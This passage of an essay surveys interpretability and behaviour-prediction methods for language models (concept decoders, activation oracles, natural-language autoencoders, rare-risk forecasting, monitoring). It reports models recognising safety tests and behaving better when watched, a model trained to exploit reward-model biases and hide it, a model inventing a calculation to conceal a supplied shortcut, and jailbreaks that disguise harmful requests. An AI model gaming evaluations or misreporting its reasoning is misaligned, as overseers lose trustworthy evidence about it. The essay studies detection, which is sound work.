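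Gao's evidence that this is feasible comes from small circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. OpenAI has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did this by training new networks designed to be readable, and Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. A commenter on the post replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and that even the answer to a single question could be wrong because of structure elsewhere that nobody had checked.

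Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved away from full reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on concrete tasks that stand in for them, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or a linear probe. The main example is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Without a theory of the whole network, Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

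The team also regrets spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders mainly by how well they reproduced activations, which was a poor measure of their usefulness. A more concrete prediction, that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, was mostly false.

Jacob Steinhardt, of the research organisation Transluce, has proposed a middle course, in which researchers choose a task that a model can do well only if it has learned something about the network's insides, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations. They would train an assistant on this task with as much data as possible, and design it so that people can read some of what it has learned. Researchers can check an answer by running the network, so training data are easy to produce. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025), which Steinhardt co-wrote, says that if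 an assistant succeeds at such a task, "its competence implies understanding". The orbit network is a reason to doubt this, because it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravitation.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Transluce built its assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the encoder takes a vector **a** of 4,096 activations from one of Llama's middle layers and calculates

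a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ and b turn the activations into 32,768 scores, one for each concept in a learned dictionary. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. W₂ turns the result into a vector that a language model can take as input. The design resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but the training rewards the encoder for helping the decoder make predictions, not for reproducing the activations.

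The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the vectors a′ and a question in plain English, such as whether the assistant is using a shortcut, and produces an answer. It never receives the original activations, so everything it gets about a token passes through 16 concepts, which a person can look up. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions.

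Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on 48-token passages of web text. Llama read the first 32 tokens, the encoder compressed its activations for tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16. The text needs no labels, so the method can use as much of it as computing power allows. But the decoder learns to predict what the passage's author wrote next, which reflects Llama's behaviour only indirectly. The group also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

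They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. To find out what Llama had assumed, they asked it several questions after each conversation and kept only the conversations in which its answers agreed. They trained on 78 attributes and tested on two that were not used in training, gender and age. Given at least 36 million tokens of web text, the decoder did about as well as LatentQA, an earlier design that reads the activations directly and has no list of concepts. Using the list therefore reduced accuracy very little on this task.

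Other tests concerned things that Llama doesn't report. The group took 50 dangerous requests that Llama normally refuses and disguised them with three known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering. One jailbreak presents the instructions as something a character reads in a dream. The group gave the decoder only the activations from the prompt, before Llama had replied, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. For the dream prompts, its answers identified the harmful request half the time, while the other methods, including asking Llama directly, did so less than 30 percent of the time. For a more complicated word game, removing the limit of 16 concepts per token more than tripled the score, so 16 was apparently too few. The scores for all the methods are somewhat inflated, because the group tried three wordings of the question and kept the best one for each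 method.

In another test, Llama had to name a very large prime number, such as the 9,973rd, and the prompt supplied the answer as a secret shortcut. When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it usually made up a clever calculation. The decoder's answers often mentioned the shortcut. Under the 16-concept limit, the decoder began to do this only after 72 million tokens of training. LatentQA did nearly as well as the best version of the decoder.

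More training data helped on most of these tasks, but the concepts' readability stopped improving at around 100 million tokens. Huang and colleagues measured readability by having one model write a description of each concept and checking how well another model could use the description to predict when the concept would be active. With enough data, ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features active did better on this measure. They suspect that the prediction task may be too easy to force the encoder to learn more.

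The list of concepts is meant to let a person check the decoder's answers. When Llama refuses a dangerous request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. That description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept may well be active on many harmless prompts.

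A second example is more convincing. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. September 11 comes after September 9, so reading the numbers as dates would produce this error. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in more than 90 percent of these comparisons, and the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent. The evidence that dates cause the error comes from an earlier experiment, in which researchers corrected it by suppressing neurons that respond to dates. The decoder pointed to the right cause, which would have been useful to anyone who didn't already know it.

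### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, which answer typed questions about a language model's activations and have no list of concepts. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers add activations from that model to the oracle's own activations at a few placeholder tokens, type a question after them, and train the oracle to answer it.

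Some of the oracle's training questions were about models that had been told how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer from the activations alone. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text is positive. The largest share of the training data came from ordinary text, where the oracle had to predict the words just before or just after the token that an activation came from.

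The team then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had altered. One was trained to play the game Taboo, so it gave clues to a secret word but never said the word, even when asked directly. The team took activations from the token that marks the start of the model's reply and asked the oracle for the secret word. Another model had begun to behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful data. For this model, the team gave the oracle the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and asked what the training had been about.

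The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tests. On the fourth, simple prompting worked better for extracting the model's secret. These results are good evidence that the oracles work on unseen cases, because the researchers knew the right answers and had trained the oracles only on the unaltered models. Performance improved with more training data and more varied data in all four language models they tried.

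An oracle answers in plain English but doesn't show how the model's activations led to the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has picked up several clues about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle might put the clues together itself and answer "Irish", which would be true of the user but wrong about what the model had concluded. Oracles might also make up plausible guesses. They are slow, since answering one question takes more computation than the model needed to produce the activation.

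### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found this kind of guessing in oracles they trained at Anthropic. When they asked one about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10 percent in either direction. They think an oracle can base a guess on the question, and their main method doesn't use questions.

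A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes a single activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared distance between the two, and the group reports the result as

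share of variation explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text loses at least a fifth of the variation.

The system predicts activations, not behaviour, and the score does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two networks could therefore develop a private code. To avoid this, the group first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which it had prompted to describe what a language model would need to keep track of at a given point in a text. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In early runs without it, the text sometimes turned to gibberish while the score rose. To check the finished systems for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions,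 shuffled their order and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contained many invented details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Training did not make such false claims rarer. Broad themes were right more often than specifics, and a claim that appeared at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. They had no similar way to check claims about what the network was computing.

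The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found faulty training examples, whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language. This study thus produced a new fact that was independently confirmed, which the interpretability studies of folding networks had not done, although the fact was about the network's own training.

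The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of the model's activations at the end of the first line. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to the new rhyme. The description had therefore captured something the model used, at least in part.

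Anthropic's most important use of the method is detecting when a model treats a conversation as a test without saying so. The group picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated descriptions for them, and flagged the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of conversations on 10 of 16 standard evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test in its own words.

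Flagging a conversation on the strength of one description in 50 makes false alarms likely. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percent

of conversations would be flagged for no reason. The better evidence comes from changing the conditions. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, the rate went up or down as expected on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like everyday requests, the rate fell or stayed the same every time. But in one scenario, which tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, simply reading the model's reasoning turned up more suspicion than the descriptions did. The 50 tokens had probably missed the relevant passages. The rates are useful for comparing one test with another, but a rate of 20 percent doesn't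 mean that the model suspects a test 20 percent of the time.

The group also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its makers had first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents that could read the descriptions sometimes found the cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

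The researchers had some advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They knew from earlier work which layer represents reward-model biases, and descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The descriptions also did little to help the agents find more individual quirks. The computation required is another limit. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

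### Models trained to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainer models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. One experiment is activation patching, which Lu and colleagues used on folding networks. For example, the researchers replace some of a language model's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicts whether the output changes and what it becomes. In another experiment, the researchers remove part of the input, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts whether the answer will change. Explainers were also trained to describe which inputs activate a given direction inside the network. For all three tasks, the group ran the experiments first and used the results as training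 data, so the explainers predict the results of these experiments roughly as AlphaFold predicts the results of crystallography.

The group also wanted to know whether a model can learn to explain itself better than it can explain other models. All the explainers in the table describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. The first score is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how closely the explainer's descriptions of features not used in training match the reference descriptions. The second score is the correlation, times 100, between the activity predicted from the explainer's description and the real activity. It uses whole activation vectors, which none of the explainers had been trained on.

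| Explainer | Unseen features | Whole activation vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the model itself) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with better conversion of activations | 74 | 34 |
| No explainer; description copied from the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

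Li and colleagues call this privileged access, meaning that a model trained to explain itself does better than a more capable model trained to explain it. They found the same pattern in the other two tasks. But the predecessor did just as well as the model itself, so the advantage seems to come from how similar the two networks are inside. The larger model also improved a great deal after the researchers trained a layer to convert Llama-3.1-8B's activations into its own format, which supports this interpretation. The explainer is a separate copy with altered weights, so this isn't quite a model reporting on itself.

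The two columns use different measures, so they can't be compared. Li and colleagues also scored the unseen features by correlation. On that measure, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 45 on unseen features and 50 on whole activation vectors, so it did no worse on the unfamiliar type of input, whereas Qwen3-8B fell from 41 to 21. Another automated method wrote the reference descriptions, and they are rough. They scored only 43 on the same measure, and a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. An explainer trained on these descriptions will learn their mistakes. Its main benefit is speed, since a researcher can get likely answers first and then run only the experiments that look interesting.

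### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company can test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users may send it billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates from a small test what will happen at the larger scale. The method uses only the model's outputs and output probabilities, not its activations.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer tomorrow. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Most of the danger usually comes from the few prompts with the highest p. To forecast these, the group converts each p into a score,

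ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that for the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The group fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the worst one should have a score near the point where S = 1/n, so its expected score is

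ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a,

where a is negative.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 percent have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent have a p of at least one in 100,000. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If the straight line continues, −ln p will fall by another sixth each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to 9.6 for 10,000 prompts and 8.0 for 100,000. The forecast p for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore e^(−8.0), or about one in 3,000, which makes that prompt more than 30 times as likely to cause harm as the worst prompt in the test.

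Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts asking for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most tests they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate that directly instead of collecting millions of replies.

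When the extreme-value method used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

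Some forecasts were much worse than the average. The paper also reports that 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Errors this large are not surprising for forecasts from a line fitted to ten points.

The fixed sentences and keywords used in this work are only stand-ins for harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled real replies to 313 harmful requests and had another model judge them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the group sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, another open model, the figure rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

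With so many samples, a judge that wrongly labeled one reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63 percent of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The Olmo result suggests that the judge does much better, since that error rate would have pushed Olmo's figure far above 18 percent.

Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling, and unlike Jones and colleagues they do make use of the network's insides. They steer the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from that version and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it:

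estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [P(reply) ÷ Q(reply)] × h(reply).

Here k is the number of replies, P and Q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to each reply, and h is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in 10. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful ones. If each has a weight P/Q of about 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95 percent of the time.

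The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to forecast the average and worst risk on requests they had not tested, and they report that the forecasts were accurate. These methods estimate risk, which can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but they don't identify the cause of the harmful replies. The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. This matters because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

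## How far the protein case carries over to neural networks

Behaviour predictors already detect some things about language models that the models don't report about themselves. If these predictors improved as quickly as structure predictors did, researchers might have little reason to keep studying how networks work internally. But AlphaFold succeeded under unusually good conditions, only some of which hold for neural networks. The prediction target did not change, laboratories had spent decades determining structures by experiment, evolution had produced many related sequences to compare, and CASP tested every method blind.

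### AlphaFold's four advantages

Ribonuclease has the same native state today as when Anfinsen unfolded it, so a structure solved in 1970 is still a good training example. But developers replace language models every few months, and a predictor trained on one may work badly on the next. Li and colleagues' explainers worked best on closely related models, so predictors may keep working after small updates but need retraining after large ones.

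The correct answer can also be hard to establish. Two laboratories can independently measure the coordinates of a protein's native state, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model intends to deceive a user. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a hidden aim in a model, as they did with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, so that they know what a predictor should find. But a planted aim may look different inside a network from one that arises by accident.

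Checked answers are far easier to get for a neural network's ordinary outputs than they were for proteins. The PDB took about half a century to reach 175,000 structures, while a laboratory can record that many replies from a language model in a day. But if the model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, that day's record will contain fewer than 20 examples. Even a huge archive of replies can contain few of the cases people worry about, much as the PDB contains few unstable proteins.

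Networks have no real counterpart to the evolutionary record. An alignment works because each position in a protein corresponds to a position in its relatives. Neuron 40 in one network usually does not correspond to neuron 40 in another that started training from different random weights. The nearest substitute is a network's training history, which shows how each change to the weights affected its performance. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 blog post from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, proposes a second program that would follow the training run and build up an explanation of the network as it learns, though so far this is mostly a plan.

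Blind testing is the condition that carries over worst. A protein folds the same way whether or not anyone is scoring the predictions. Researchers can hide the test prompts from whoever builds a predictor, but the model under study may still recognise that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean record in one safety test seems to have depended on its recognising the test, and a predictor trained on that record could have scored perfectly and still been wrong about how the model acts elsewhere.

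### Easy to run, hard to summarise

In one respect, networks are much easier to study than proteins. Simulations of folding are slow and approximate, whereas a network's weights and architecture give its exact equations, and running a language model on a prompt takes seconds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move any atom at will. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers know a network's training data and objective, and can build networks that are easier to study, which neuroscientists can't do with brains.

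Biologists couldn't simulate folding for most proteins, and AlphaFold let them predict the structure without doing so. Interpretability researchers have the opposite problem, because they can run a network as often as they like but struggle to describe briefly what it does.

Predicting a single reply from a network is of very little use, because running the network produces the reply. Predictors are more useful for questions that one run can't answer, such as how often a model will do something in a billion conversations, or how it would act if its circumstances changed.

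### What 10,000 clean trials leave open

Suppose a developer tries a model 10,000 times and never sees it fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about

3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003.

The developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. A rate at that limit would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number might be zero, but the trials can't distinguish zero from 100,000. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion trials without a failure.

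A biologist would be delighted with a structure predictor that was wrong three times in 10,000. Each wrong structure does limited damage, and an experiment can often catch it. A language model needs a stricter standard if a single failure could be usable instructions for a weapon. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that ordinary sampling can't tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost always find no cases of either. The difference matters in large-scale use, which can turn improbable events into "eventual certainties", according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). An output with a probability of one in a billion per use has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in a billion uses.

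The calculation also assumes that later uses resemble the trials. If one use in 1,000 is of a kind the developer never tried, and the model fails on a tenth of those, these failures occur once in 10,000 uses, or 100,000 times in a billion. No number of further trials of the old kind would reveal any of them. The problem is worse if the model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

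Accuracy alone doesn't free a behaviour predictor from this limit, because its makers train and score it on cases they have collected. Extreme-value forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues do extend beyond the sample, but they have large errors and don't cover unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

### The case for settling

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make the best-known case against reverse-engineering networks in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard large networks as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking individual molecules. People can't fully explain their own choices, and a driver often couldn't say why they picked one parking space over the next. The behavior of a similarly complex network may not have a short explanation either.

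Size is another problem. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built something far smaller in the first place. This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against short explanations of parts. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found a circuit of about 50,000 weights that detects curves. They could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Early neurons detect short edges, later ones join these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this description,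 and the small network responded to test images much as the original circuit did.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any summary will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. That is true, but a behaviour predictor that has learned the common patterns will also miss exceptions that were rare or absent in its training data, as AlphaFold did with proteins that switch folds. The argument is a reason to prefer prediction only if the predictor handles unusual cases better than a summary does.

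Their evidence from the field's track record is harder to answer. In a 2020 study, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the network with random weights. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to different kinds in a second collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. Those components explained less when the team slightly changed the format of the question. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

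The record has improved a little since then. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations helped Anthropic trace the model's replies in the wrong language to faulty training examples. But the descriptions came from a system trained to produce them, which didn't identify any circuits, so this result gives little support to the case for full reverse-engineering.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would replace the bottom-up approach with representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The method goes beyond prediction because it uses the network's internals. He and Hiscott would settle for a rough account of those internals that works, even if it leaves out the intermediate steps.

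*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from late 2022, makes a more general argument from computational irreducibility, the idea that Lawrence and colleagues borrowed from Wolfram. It applies the idea to advanced AI systems acting in the world and concludes that studying a system's internals probably won't predict its behavior any faster than running it. It cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. The project spent $1.6 billion trying to build a brain model from the bottom up, and nearly 1,000 neuroscientists boycotted it. The essay accepts that simple models of a whole system can make reliable predictions, as the gas laws do without tracking molecules, but expects such predictions to be limited in scope.

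A commenter on the essay accepted that nobody can predict an advanced system's every action but said that safety may not require it. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, works can't predict its next move but can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, looking inside a model might reveal that it checks whether it is in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the result. This seems right, and AlphaFold's success supports it, because a system's complexity doesn't determine which questions about it have shortcuts. However, AlphaFold's shortcut depended on evolutionary data, which networks lack.

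### The case for mechanisms

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that developers can't test a model on every possible input, so they need to know how its parts work together to anticipate what it will do with an untested input.

Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. They argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this, and that highlighting the label as the important part of the picture doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both an object and its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

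Anyone who thought of the label could have found this failure with one photograph. The neurons were useful because they gave researchers a reason to expect many such failures, which testing doesn't provide. But this is one example from an image network, and it doesn't show that researchers can do the same reliably for a large language model.

They answer the objection that large models have too many weights by arguing that patterns recur throughout a network and that an abstract description is often enough. They also reply to those who think people lack the right concepts that scientists regularly invent new ones. They concede that the work is slow and expensive, and may be worth doing only where the stakes are high. They suggest that insights will carry over between models, because developers increasingly use similar designs and systems that do the same difficult task efficiently may end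 up working in similar ways. The similar pairwise representations of the folding networks give this some support, though those networks also shared much of their training data.

They add that slowness could even be useful if regulators required some understanding before anyone used a system whose mistakes are hard to reverse. That is a reason to delay using such systems, but it doesn't make the understanding any easier to get.

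Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more concerned with what justifies trust. They compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can only believe for reasons outside the prediction, such as the oracle's record. AlphaFold's record in CASP and on thousands of later structures is a very good reason to trust its predictions. For a model in new conditions there may be no relevant record, and then trust has to rest on an explanation.

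They also distinguish between two standards for an explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. For example, two programs that sort a list in different ways give the same output but may take very different amounts of time on a long list. Someone who knows only the outputs can't tell which program is running, or which will fail first when memory runs short.

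They admit that their defence has a large gap. The programme assumes that people can understand most of the important things a network has learned. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but offer no argument for it. If networks rely heavily on concepts that people can't grasp even with help, reverse-engineering will stall however good the tools are. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the principle is true, because researchers tend to recognise the features that match ideas they already have.

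### Estimating behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center is trying to avoid this assumption. Its researchers want to explain networks in a formal language that a computer can read, and they expect most of these explanations to be incomprehensible to people. An explanation might be as long as the network. A program would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network's outputs are catastrophic. The estimate would follow from the network's weights rather than its past behaviour, as a structure calculated from an energy function follows from physics.

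*Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If someone can show that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe rate is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring that rate directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. The second method assumes that the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause makes all three hold together, the true rate could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

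Wu and Hilton's 2024 experiments, also from the center, ran into a version of this problem. They used language models with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often the models output rare words, ones that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, and the researchers checked the estimates against 4.3 billion runs. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the rare word and corrected for how unusual those inputs were. Another group used the model's activations. The main method in this group split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different runs, so that 65,536 real vectors gave 4.3 billion artificial ones.

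Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best. But a search fails if the dangerous input is hard to find, for example because it contains a secret phrase. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use activations. The recombining step assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* cites this assumption as the cause of a tendency to overestimate the rates of rare events.

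The center's newest method doesn't run the network at all. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with a description of the inputs as a whole and calculate how each layer changes it. A simple case shows how. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is then exactly

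σ ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ,

and nobody has to try a single input to find this out. After the first layer, the values no longer follow a perfect bell curve. The method therefore keeps track of cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first is the mean, the second measures spread and correlation, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate and takes more computation.

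On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method had around 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. It did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling can't usefully estimate the probability of events rarer than one in 5,700, but the method's typical error was under 30 percent for events 100 times rarer than that. With eight hidden layers, however, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

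All these networks had random weights and received random numbers as inputs. The guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights have been adjusted to perform a task. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the result part of the "base case", by analogy with a proof by induction. The researchers would also have to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, which nobody can describe with a formula. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists this among the parts still needed.

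The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, shows how far we are from understanding neural networks. The best-studied ones are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the center has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Nearly 100 percent | Full understanding; error rate of 1 in 13,000 worked out from the weights |
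| 32 | 3 | 98.5 percent | More or less full understanding; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 percent | Partial understanding; no estimate that matches sampling |

For the 432-weight network, the researchers worked out what several neurons compute, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one entry left out. They used this idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that was right 99 percent of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, so they still didn't know how the trained network did the task. They would consider it a major research breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as sampling even for this network, which is tiny compared with large language models that have billions of weights.

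The challenge has some of the qualities that made CASP productive. The target is fixed and public, and the standard for success is clear. A method has to be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, on average over many similar networks.

### Monitoring and triage

A predictor is enough when mistakes do little harm and someone can check the cases that matter, as when monitoring a model's conversations for signs of harm. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it will flag about 90 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Most of the flags are wrong, but reviewers have to read fewer than 1,100 conversations instead of a million. They can judge each one by reading it, without knowing how the monitor reached its decision. Sparse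 autoencoders have also done poorly at detecting harmful intent, which suggests that readable parts add little here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a rougher explanation may be enough for monitoring.

The monitor would still miss 10 harmful conversations in the million, and it might miss more if users changed their behaviour. Developers therefore have to keep testing it on new cases.

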